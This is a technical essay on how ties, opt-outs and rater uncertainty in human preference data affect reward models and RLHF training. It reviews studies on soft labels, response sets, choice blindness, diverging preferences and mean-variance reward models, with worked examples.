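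The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both make ties most likely when two scores are equal, so every tie counts as evidence that the scores are close. But the studies of indecision and chatbot draws indicate that raters also answer "tie" for reasons largely unrelated to closeness. A better estimate of ν or δ can't correct this, because it changes how often the models predict ties, and they still treat each tie as evidence of close scores.

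Suppose A cites a real court case, B cites an invented one, and the 20 raters who answered "tie" could not tell which was real. The 80 who could judge preferred A by three to one, which gives a margin of 1.10, the best estimate available. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer would reduce the margin to 0.85, and the Rao-Kupper model would reduce it to 0.90. In tie-aware DPO, each of the 20 ties would pull the margin towards zero, training the model to treat the real case and the invented one as equally good.

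## Other ways to measure a rater's uncertainty

A "tie" can mean that the outputs are equal or that the rater is unsure, and a developer needs more information than the choice itself to tell which. The simplest way to get it is to ask the rater. Other methods are meant to detect doubt that raters don't report and may not notice.

### Strength and confidence

*Strength* is how much better the rater thinks one output is, and *confidence* is how sure she is of her choice. If two answers differ only by a typo, she can be certain that the one without it is slightly better. If two answers recommend opposite treatments for a disease, she may believe that one is far better without being sure which. A single grade can't record both strength and confidence. Llama 2's lowest grade, for example, covered both small differences and doubt.

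Mixing up the two can mislead training. Suppose that the rater gives a probability q that A is better, and that the reward model predicts a probability p. The developer can replace the usual loss with

loss = −q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals q, so an answer of 70% leads to a margin of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and an answer of 50% to a margin of 0, just as counting a tie as half a win does. But the rater who spots the typo will answer 100%, and training will keep pushing the margin up although the difference is trivial. "Slightly better" is the more useful answer for that pair, though the probability is more useful for the two treatments.

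### Probabilities in place of labels

The best test of asking raters for probabilities is in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), which used small, blurry photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as trucks, frogs and aeroplanes. For an earlier dataset, about 51 people had each chosen one label per picture. Researchers had used the share of people who chose each label as a *soft label*, a set of probabilities instead of a single answer.

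Collins and colleagues objected that these shares don't measure the doubt within each person. If all 51 people are 51% sure that a picture shows a truck and 49% sure that it shows a car, they will all answer "truck", and the soft label will be 100% truck. Likewise, if every rater only slightly prefers A, forced choice will produce a unanimous vote for A.

The team recruited 248 people and showed them 1,000 pictures, most of which earlier raters had disagreed on. For each picture, a rater named the most likely label and its probability, could do the same for the second most likely, and ticked any labels that were definitely wrong. The team spread the remaining probability evenly over the other labels that the rater hadn't ruled out. If a rater gave truck 70% and car 20%, and ruled out all but two of the other labels, those two would get 5% each.

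About six people gave probabilities for each picture's label. Image classifiers trained on these soft labels did about as well as classifiers trained on single labels from 51 people per picture. But a rater typically took 32 seconds to give probabilities and 1.8 seconds to give a single label, so six raters spent about 192 seconds on a picture, while 51 spent about 92. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage is unclear when rating time is included. Their method makes most sense when qualified raters are scarce, as in medicine.

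When the researchers kept each rater's two most likely labels but ignored the percentages, the classifiers' average error on one measure was 1.300, compared with 1.281 when they used everything. They conclude that the percentages help, but the difference is smaller than the margin of error, which was about 0.06 either way. Asking raters only to mark two plausible answers may work nearly as well, and the researchers estimate it would take less than half the time.

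Probabilities are harder to interpret when raters judge preferences. If raters are identifying the object in a picture, a researcher can check whether people who say "70%" are right 70% of the time. Researchers can't check this when raters choose the friendlier of two poems, and one person's 70% may express the same confidence as another's 90%. Collins and colleagues also asked raters to consider how 100 other people might answer. With preferences, that could lead raters to predict popular taste instead of reporting their own.

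Averaging can also lose information when a question does have a right answer. Suppose six raters check a drug dose, and each is 60% sure that the answer is A rather than B. Their average is 60%. But if their evidence is independent and the two answers started out equally likely, each rater's odds of 1.5 to 1 multiply to 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, so the group should be 92% sure of A.

### Ticking every reasonable answer

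Raters can also express doubt without numbers, by ticking every answer they consider reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call the ticked answers a *response set* and study their use in choosing AI judges. Developers usually pick the judge whose ratings best match human ratings collected under forced choice.

This can go wrong when a question has more than one sensible reading. Whether "You people never learn" is toxic depends on who is speaking to whom, so a rater may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable. Suppose that 30 of 100 raters accept only "toxic", 40 accept only "not toxic" and 30 accept both. The result under forced choice depends on what the last 30 do:

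| How the 30 raters who accept both answers choose | "Toxic" | "Not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| All say "toxic" | 60 | 40 |
| They split evenly | 45 | 55 |
| All say "not toxic" | 30 | 70 |

The response sets are the same in every row, with 60 ticks for "toxic" and 70 for "not toxic".

Suppose that when both answers fit, people split evenly, while an AI judge with the same response sets always picks "toxic". Over 100 runs, the judge's majority verdict will be "toxic" and the human one "not toxic", so the judge will look wrong even though its response sets match the raters'. Another judge might have only one answer in each response set and pick "toxic" 45 times out of 100. It will match the human votes perfectly, but if asked to tick every answer that fits, it would tick "toxic" only 45 times, compared with 60 for the raters.

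Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal raters' response sets unless each possible set has its own option. The 45–55 split fits the 100 raters above, but it also fits a group in which nobody sees any ambiguity, and infinitely many groups in between. A yes-or-no question has three possible sets, so it is enough to add a "maybe" option and instruct raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. A five-point scale has 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible sets, so letting raters tick every reasonable answer is more practical than giving them a menu of 31 options.

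For pairwise comparisons, the researchers recommend a clearly defined "tie" option. A button labelled only "tie" probably isn't clear enough, because a rater who thinks either output could reasonably win may not regard them as equal.

Developers who already have forced choices can collect answers in both formats for a small sample. From that sample, they need only the share of raters choosing "not toxic" who would also have ticked "toxic". With an even split in the example, this is 15 out of 55, or 27%. The share of all raters who find "toxic" reasonable is then 45% + 27% × 55%, or 60%, which is the correct figure.

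To see how much this matters, the researchers took 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a text was toxic or whether a summary was fluent. They asked each AI judge to rate every item ten times in each format. The judges resolved ambiguity very differently. On fluency, when a judge's forced choice was negative, the chance that its response set included the positive answer ranged from 10% to 53% across judges.

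The researchers then picked the judge that agreed best with people and tested it on filtering out bad outputs and estimating how common they were. In the published version of the study, which covers nine AI models, judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first on the toxicity task and Mistral Small second to last, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's.

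These results depend on simulated human raters, because the datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer. They tried a range of values based on the AI judges and used the same value for every item in a task. They also scored the practical jobs against these assumed response sets, which favours a method based on response sets. The 31% therefore shows how badly the standard method can fail, but it isn't an estimate of the typical failure.

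Rating a sample of 100 items in both formats, forced choice and response set, was enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. When only forced-choice ratings were available, comparing the full split of votes usually worked better than comparing majority answers. It did nearly as well as using response sets, as long as fewer than about 20–30% of the raters who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one.

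A response set shows which answers a rater would accept, but not why. Someone who ticks both answers may be quite sure that the question has two readings, or may have no idea which answer is right. Guerdan and colleagues also warn that ticking every acceptable answer may take raters more thought than choosing one, but they did not measure how much more.

### How long the rater takes

Software can record a rater's response time without any extra work from her. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) adds response times to algorithms that learn what a person likes from a series of choices, based on the idea that people decide faster when their preference is stronger.

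Psychologists often explain this with the *drift diffusion model*. As the rater thinks, her impression wanders back and forth between A and B, but drifts towards the output she prefers. When it reaches a boundary on either side, she clicks. In the simplest version, the chance that she chooses A follows the Bradley-Terry formula with some margin m. If she takes T seconds on average when she has no preference, then

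average decision time = T × tanh(m/2) / (m/2)

where tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. If T is 4 seconds, the model predicts:

| Margin | Chance of choosing the preferred output | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 seconds |
| 1 | 73% | 3.7 seconds |
| 3 | 95% | 2.4 seconds |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1.3 seconds |

Decision time barely changes between margins of 0 and 1, although the rater goes from no preference to a noticeable one. Between margins of 3 and 6, her choices hardly change but her decision time nearly halves. If the model is right, response time is better for telling strong preferences from very strong ones than for finding undecided raters.

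The formula also ignores reading time. A rater may need two or three minutes to read a pair of 300-word answers, so differences in reading speed, text length and interruptions will hide a difference of a second or two in decision time. Response time should work better for short video clips like those Christiano and colleagues used, which people compared in a few seconds. Even then, a careless click is fast and will look like a strong preference.

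### Preferences built while answering

Confidence ratings, probabilities and response sets all rely on the rater to notice her doubt. Work by the psychologist Paul Slovic suggests that she often won't. He argued in 1995 that people don't have a complete ranking of options in mind, but build a preference while answering, from whatever considerations occur to them. In research he published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, people chose one of two options but gave the other a higher value when they put numbers on them. A preference built this way may feel firm, even if a different question would have produced the opposite one.

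Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this idea to the ratings behind AI training. They divide raters' answers into four kinds:

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference built on the spot, which varies with the context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
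| Measurement artifact | A misunderstood task or unread text | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not fully formed | Train on it |

The second kind is the hardest to handle. If a rater prefers A in 75% of contexts, a Bradley-Terry margin of log 3 ≈ 1.10 describes that weak preference reasonably well, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible. But they worry that the other 25% may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the outputs, which a model shouldn't learn.

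One study measured how stable ratings are by comparing the same person's ratings on pairs of similar prompts. It counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a prompt was, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

Both counts include reasonable differences. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical replies as well as identical prompts, and raters can reasonably score different replies differently. The PluriHarms ratings covered seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. One of those four pairs asked how a school records grades and what personal details it keeps about its pupils. By the study's figures, about 106 of the 240 differences went in the direction the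 researchers thought correct. Removing these leaves about 134 of 673, or 20%.

The rate also depends on which pairs are chosen. When the researchers applied the same similarity threshold to a wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, 55% counted as inconsistent.

The three PluriHarms pairs with equivalent prompts provide better evidence. In 17% of cases, a person's scores for the two wordings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to much the same request worded differently. For this pair, the average score was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other. Random carelessness would not favour one wording, so many raters must have responded to the wording itself. In each of the other two pairs, the two wordings had almost the same average score.

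### What 44 repeated ratings can show

The researchers then tried to classify 44 inconsistent ratings, in which a PRISM participant had given identical replies from the same AI model to the same prompt scores that differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could see no basis for a preference. Another person was shown a chatbot's noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and scored it 87 the first time and 54 the second. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

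These labels are the researchers' interpretations, as they acknowledge. They report that content strongly predicted the classification, and that all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes. But one of their main criteria for a non-attitude was that the content offered no plausible basis for a preference, so the link largely follows from how they defined the category. The same greeting may also be more welcome in one conversation than in another. Because they classified only inconsistent ratings, the 57% figure for non-attitudes doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

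The most striking claim in the study is that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This result rests on a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't use repeated ratings at all. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected for random prompts

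A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across random prompts. The researchers read this as a sign of weak or missing preferences. However, a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, and a careful rater should score them differently. A rater who marks every privacy question as equally harmful gets a lower ratio than one who rates some as worse than others.

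Raters with below-average ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, so keeping only them was bound to change some verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of the more consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent ones reversed it on 11. Some verdicts would probably change with any random half of the raters, since a small change in score can reverse the verdict on a prompt near the cut-off. The simulation shows that the choice of raters affects the verdicts, but not that the raters kept are more accurate. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

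### Is it only carelessness or noise?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain these inconsistencies, because they persist among raters who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and because they vary with wording and content. This is convincing for the reactor prompts, where the average score moved, but less so for "Hi there!", where boredom seems at least as likely as a missing preference. The difference may not matter much to a developer, since neither kind of answer should influence training.

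Another objection is that statisticians already have tools for noisy data, such as models that estimate each rater's reliability. The researchers reply that the four kinds of answer need different remedies. A model can give less weight to a careless rater, but it can't fix a confusing question. They also argue that inconsistency goes together with lenient harm ratings, so it isn't ordinary noise. That argument is weaker, because strict raters may be more consistent than lenient ones without any one person's errors leaning in a particular direction.

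The cheapest check they recommend is to repeat 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters are less likely to remember their first answer. On a project with 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. Testing different wordings as well would add 15–25% to the cost, and a full study with delayed repeats and interviews would add at least 50%.

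Repeats can reveal doubt even under forced choice. If a rater chooses A with probability p each time, and doesn't remember her first answer, she will make the same choice twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

A rater who sees the same pair twice has a 50% chance of making the same choice both times if she guesses. The chance is 62.5% if she picks the output she prefers 75% of the time, and 82% if she picks it 90% of the time. Over 20 repeated pairs, the guesser will match her earlier choice about 10 times and the 90% rater about 16 times. Chance alone typically moves these counts by about two, so 20 repeats can identify a rater who guesses on everything, but they can't measure anyone's uncertainty precisely or identify which of her other judgements were guesses.

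### Defending a choice one did not make

If raters build preferences on the spot, they may fail to notice when somebody changes their answers. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then secretly showed them the rejected face and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time.

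Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with chatbot replies. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs and, for half of them, explained their choice on the next page. That page showed only the reply they had chosen, but four times it secretly showed the rejected one instead. Participants failed to object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

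For example, one participant preferred a reply that discussed the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed the rejected reply, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised that reply for being specific and accurate.

The experiment doesn't show that 91% of preferences are empty. The swap came after the choice, so it couldn't affect the label that a developer would store. Participants also saw only one reply on the second page, so they couldn't compare it with the other. Someone can have a real preference for A, forget the details a moment later, and find something good to say about B when asked.

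The explanations themselves suggest that many original preferences survived. AI models, with some human checking, traced each explanation to one of the two replies:

| Participant's explanation | Number | Share of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Matched the reply originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the swapped reply | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

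In more than a third of cases, people looking at the swapped reply described the one they had chosen, so they evidently remembered something about it, whether or not they noticed the swap. Some may have noticed and said nothing, since Wu found some sign of awareness in 40% of participants, including signs from a questionnaire afterwards. People defended the opposite choice with specific reasons only in the 42 explanations that matched the swapped reply, and even these don't show that the first choice was a guess.

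Participants may also have had only weak preferences within these pairs. Their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Showing each pair again later would test this more directly. If people who missed a swap changed their choices more often than people who hadn't experienced one, the swap would have either revealed a weak preference or created a new one. Earlier research on faces found that swaps influenced later choices. Wu lists the stability of repeated choices as a question for future work.

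### Mislabelling the closest pairs

Wu also measured what wrong labels do to a reward model. The experiment used Anthropic's public collection of about 160,000 comparisons and reversed some of the labels before training. The table shows how often the smaller of two reward models then picked a different winner from the same model trained on the original labels:

| Labels reversed | New pairs with a different winner |
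|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Reversing the closest 30% of pairs did almost as much damage as reversing half of all labels at random, which makes the labels uninformative. A larger reward model also did far worse when the closest pairs had the wrong labels. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns. That is true of correctly labelled pairs, because the gradient of the loss is largest where the margin is small. But a clear pair with the wrong label produces an even larger gradient, so the loss formula alone doesn't explain the result.

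If it holds up, the finding matters because raters are most likely to choose arbitrarily on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the closest group, while raters who guess will get about half of them right. Guessing on the closest 30% of pairs would reverse about 15% of all labels, so the damage should be smaller. It could approach Wu's result only if raters shared a habit that led most of them to the wrong answer.

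The experiments on people also don't show that swaps go unnoticed mainly on close pairs. Wu's evidence for that comes from AI judges, which were more likely to accept a false statement about their earlier choice when that choice had disagreed with the human label. Such disagreement is only a rough sign that the judge's preference was weak.

A developer could easily overlook this kind of damage. With 30% of labels reversed at random, the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 4.5 percentage points. With half the labels reversed, using the reward model to choose the best of 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, even though the reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising as the number of answers grew.

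### Doubt that the rater does not notice

The methods differ in cost, but also in whether they could reveal that a rater is unsure when she believes she isn't:

| Method | Extra cost | What it detects | Doubt she doesn't notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rating | One more answer | Doubt she is aware of | No |
| Probabilities | 32 seconds instead of 1.8 per picture | Doubt she is aware of, in finer steps | No |
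| Response set | More thought; nobody has measured how much | Several answers she finds reasonable | No |
| Response time | Almost none | Slow decisions, mixed with slow reading | Sometimes |
| Repeated items | 5–10% more judgements | Answers that change over time | Yes, if she forgets her first answer |
| Different wordings | 15–25% in total, with repeats | Answers that depend on wording | Yes |
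| Secret swaps | Deception, a written explanation and a debriefing | Failure to object to a changed answer | Unclear |

Secret swaps are poorly suited to routine use because they require a developer to mislead its own raters, and because raters can miss a swap for too many different reasons.

Repeated items are more practical, and they can also show whether a quicker measure, such as stated confidence, works. A developer could ask for confidence on every pair and repeat a small share of them. If raters who say "very sure" make the same choice again far more often than raters who say "not sure", the developer can rely on stated confidence for the pairs it didn't repeat. The small repeat session in the study of chatbot memory fits this pattern, since stronger preferences were more stable there.

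Even repeating items won't reveal a rater who is consistent for a bad reason. Someone who can't judge two legal answers and always picks the longer one will give the same answer every time, quickly and perhaps with complete confidence. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a related problem with the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent while answering different questions. To find these cases, a developer has to vary the feature raters may be relying on, for example by padding the weaker answer, or ask raters what they think the question means.

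## Whether training should respect opt-outs

A developer who has collected ties, skips and "can't tell" answers can train on them, delete them or stop offering those options. The choice depends on how much these answers show about the outputs and on what a model learns without them.

### Reasons to use them

People decline more often when a judgement is hard, so an opt-out carries some information about the item. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, found this pattern among ten people who had sorted 2,999 consumer complaints by product and could leave any blank. They answered 97.2% of the time on the tenth of complaints that were easiest for a trained classifier, and 82.7% of the time on the hardest tenth.

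In their theory, a blank can help a model learn only if the probability r that a person answers an item depends on what the model is trying to learn, and not just on the person's habits. The information in whether an answer arrives is also proportional to r(1 − r), which is 0.25 when r is 0.5 but only 0.03 when r is 0.97. In practice the benefit was small. A method that used this information to choose which complaints to send out had an error rate about 0.1 percentage points lower than a method that allowed only for the lost labels, when both were near 23%.

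The harm from ignoring opt-outs is easier to show. When every pair must have a winner, training can produce wide margins between equally good outputs, as it did with the artificially tied translations. Majority votes have a similar effect. Suppose three raters prefer A and two prefer B. A majority label records only that A won, so the loss keeps falling as A's margin grows. With a soft label of 60%, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41.

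Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained reward models on majority labels and on soft labels, and the majority labels produced wider margins. The two reward models were about equally good at picking the best of several answers. But when the researchers used them for reinforcement learning, the language model trained with majority labels soon wrote worse answers, as judged by a stronger reward model. With soft labels, the decline was either absent or slower. Split votes are different from opt-outs, but a developer who converts either one into a single preference is treating a close call as a clear win.

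Deleting every pair that raters found hard causes a different problem, because the reward model is trained only on easy comparisons. Close pairs become more common as the language model improves, as they did with Llama 2, so the reward model has to rank kinds of pairs it was never trained on.

Developers can also use close pairs without treating them as wins. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of answers scored by AI models. They trained a language model with DPO on the pairs whose scores differed clearly. For the closest tenth or so, they trained it only to imitate the higher-scoring answer, without training it against the other one. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the length-adjusted win rate was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on all the pairs. Imitating the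 higher-scoring answers in the close pairs also worked better on this measure than dropping those pairs.

The method did worse than ordinary DPO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard (16.6% against 20.4%). When the researchers treated half of the pairs as close, the AlpacaEval result fell to 3.8%, almost exactly the model's score before this training. Imitation makes sense if both answers in a pair are good, but if both are bad, the model learns to copy a bad answer.

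### Reasons not to

How often people opt out depends on who is judging. The ten people in the complaints study all saw the same items, but the person most willing to answer left about 3% blank and the least willing about 25%. That eightfold difference is larger than the sixfold difference between the easiest and hardest complaints. A developer who treats each blank as information about the item will therefore partly be measuring the rater's temperament. Earlier studies showed that fatigue, pay and the wording of the button also change the opt-out rate.

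Clean pairs also train better under standard losses. Pang and colleagues trained three models with DPO, each on 5,000 pairs, and results got steadily worse as the difference between the two scores shrank. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) similarly reports that DPO did worse on full datasets the more conflicting preferences they contained, while training on a selected part still worked well. These results are a good reason not to train ordinary DPO on hard pairs as if one response had won, but a weaker reason to ignore opt-outs, since a developer needs some sign of which pairs are hard to be able to remove them.

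Researchers disagree about whether to remove difficult examples from training data. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) argues for filtering out examples that are too difficult for the model, whereas *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the pairs to which a trained model gives the smallest reward gap. Both measure difficulty with a model, but a pair that is difficult for a model can be easy for people. If raters firmly prefer the answer that cites a real court case, and the reward model scores both answers equally, the pair is especially useful for training. If the raters can't choose either, the pair provides little information about which answer is better. The model scores are the same in both cases, but a record of the raters' opt-outs can distinguish them.

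The most serious objection is that people who opt out may still lean one way. If undecided raters leaned as the participants in the kidney experiment seem to have done, 71% of them would pick the same output when pressed, which corresponds to a margin of 0.90. A tie label would train that margin towards zero. A developer can preserve this information by asking anyone who opts out which output they would pick if they had to. This records both their leaning and their doubt, and requires one more click.

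### What lies behind split votes

The objections above would matter less if developers knew why people found a pair hard. The best evidence on this comes from disagreement between raters. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had previously released only combined labels. They called a pair *diverging* if raters disagreed about which output was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, at least one rater thought the first output was significantly better and at least one thought the second was.

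The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then independently classified another 50 pairs from each dataset. The columns add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several causes.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
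| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model claimed it was unable | 4% | 4% |
| One output complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
| Both refused, but in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. The table makes this plausible, but the high rate of disagreement doesn't prove it. If four raters all had the same preference, and each independently picked the wrong output 12% of the time, they would still disagree on about 40% of pairs (1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴). The conclusion therefore depends on how the researchers interpreted the pairs. A difference in length between two outputs gives people a reason to disagree,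 but it doesn't show that either person would make the same choice again. The researchers agreed moderately with each other about the causes of disagreement, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

When raters had agreed on a winner, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the output it scored higher a 79% chance of winning, on average. When most raters had called the pair a tie, the average was still 66%. Training on every individual judgement lowered these figures to 67% and 58%.

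The researchers describe the reward models as about as decisive on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. That slightly overstates the result for one model, which was trained to predict HelpSteer2's average scores. The typical gap between its predicted scores for the two responses was 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 0.86 on ties and 1.22 on diverging pairs, about halfway between the other two. The gap was 1.34 on the pairs with strong preferences on both sides. Even so, reinforcement learning with this model would give a substantial reward for satisfying one group of raters at the expense of another.

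### One unsure rater or two sure ones

Raters can split evenly because they have no preference or because they disagree. If 100 raters compare outputs A and B and all of them guess, each output gets about 50 votes. The same split occurs if 50 raters firmly prefer A and 50 firmly prefer B. A Bradley-Terry model learns a margin of about 0 in both cases.

Repeating the pair would separate the guessers from the others, but so would an opt-out button, because many of the guessers would press it and few of the others would. Perhaps the best argument for offering one is that it lets a developer distinguish doubt from disagreement without paying for every judgement twice. This works only if the developer keeps the individual answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on human disagreement in language data, urges developers to release each annotator's labels for similar reasons.

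The model can write either A or B if no rater can tell them apart. But if raters are evenly divided, each output will disappoint half of them, and a third output that both sides find acceptable may be better.

The strength of each side's preference also matters, but votes don't record it. If 60% of users prefer A by 2 units of reward and 40% prefer B by 4, A wins about 54% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. But B's average reward is higher by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 units. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, describes a result by Shirali and colleagues in which, under certain conditions, the best single model for a mixed population is the one with the highest average reward. Finding that model may require knowing which rater gave which answer, and developers often lack that information.

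### Rewards with a spread

A reward model can represent disagreement if it predicts a range of rewards for each output instead of one number. In the *mean-variance* model of Zhang and colleagues, each output's reward follows a bell curve with an average and a spread. The difference between two outputs' rewards determines a rater's answer. If the difference is less than 0.5, she answers "tie". She calls the output with the higher reward slightly better if the difference is between 0.5 and 1.5, and significantly better if it is more than 1.5.

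Suppose that output A's average is 1 unit above B's. The spread, measured as a standard deviation for each output, then decides how far raters' answers differ:

| Rater's answer | Spread of 0.2 | Spread of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 4% | 36% |
| A slightly better | 92% | 28% |
| Tie | 4% | 22% |
| B slightly better | 0% | 11% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 4% |

Training adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted percentages resemble the raters' answers. When many raters call two outputs equal, the fitted model also predicts that people who like one will tend to like the other, which makes the difference between the rewards vary less.

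The researchers also trained a simpler model on HelpSteer2 to predict what share of raters would give an output each score from 1 to 5. It measures how divisive an output is by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. The product is 0.25 if half the raters would give a 1 and half a 5, and 0 if everyone would give a 3.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods using AUROC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen other pair. Random guessing would score 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between rewards as a sign of disagreement.

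| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Shares of scores from 1 to 5 | — | 0.648 |

The best new model beat the best Bradley-Terry model at identifying divisive pairs by about 0.16 on each dataset. On MultiPref, this was the mean-variance model, which also predicted which output raters preferred about as well as before (66.4% against 66.3%). However, the Bradley-Terry models had scored below 0.5, the level of guessing, so part of the gain only brings the score up to chance. A score of 0.648 means that the method picks the wrong one about one time in three when choosing which of two pairs is divisive. That is accurate enough to suggest pairs for people to check, but not to delete pairs automatically.

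A model can't learn how wide the spread should be from wins and losses alone. If A's average is 1 unit above B's and both spreads are 1, A wins 76% of the time. If the difference is 10 and both spreads are 10, A also wins 76% of the time. Fang and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears with two coarse quality judgements per output, such as whether it is at least "normal" and whether it is at least "good". If the cut-offs for these judgements are −1 and 1, and an output passes the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time, its average must be 1 and its spread 2. The tie button has a similar benefit in the mean-variance model, because a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for ties sets the scale of the rewards.

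With these extra judgements, a reward model trained on MultiPref chose the right output on the RewardBench benchmark in 78% to 82% of cases, compared with 73% without them. But the judgements came from other AI models, so the reward model may have improved partly by copying them.

Fang and colleagues also got better answers by selecting outputs by a low estimate of their reward instead of the average. Suppose output A has an average of 1 and a spread of 2, while output C has an average of 0.8 and a spread of 0.3. At the 20th percentile of predicted reward, A scores −0.68 and C scores 0.55, so the developer chooses C. This protects users from outputs that some of them would hate, but it could also make a model bland, since an original joke has a wider spread than a dull one.

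A bell curve represents two opposed groups of raters poorly because it peaks between them, where there may be no raters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human disagreement is often polarised in this way. Its reward model can predict a distribution with several peaks, and did so more often for outputs that had divided the raters.

### Matching the treatment to the cause

No single treatment suits every opt-out. If the developer knows why a rater declined, the choice is usually straightforward:

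| Reason for the opt-out | Treatment | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs are equally good | Tie loss | The margin should be close to zero |
| The rater leans one way but isn't sure | Lower weight | The label is probably right but may be wrong |
| People want different things | Distribution of rewards | One score would hide the conflict |
| The rater lacks the knowledge | More expert rater | The question has an answer that she can't supply |
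| The question is unclear | Clearer question | Raters may be answering different questions |
| Both outputs are bad | Penalty on both | A margin can't record low quality |
| The rater is tired or unwilling | Another rater, or exclusion | The opt-out reveals nothing about the outputs |

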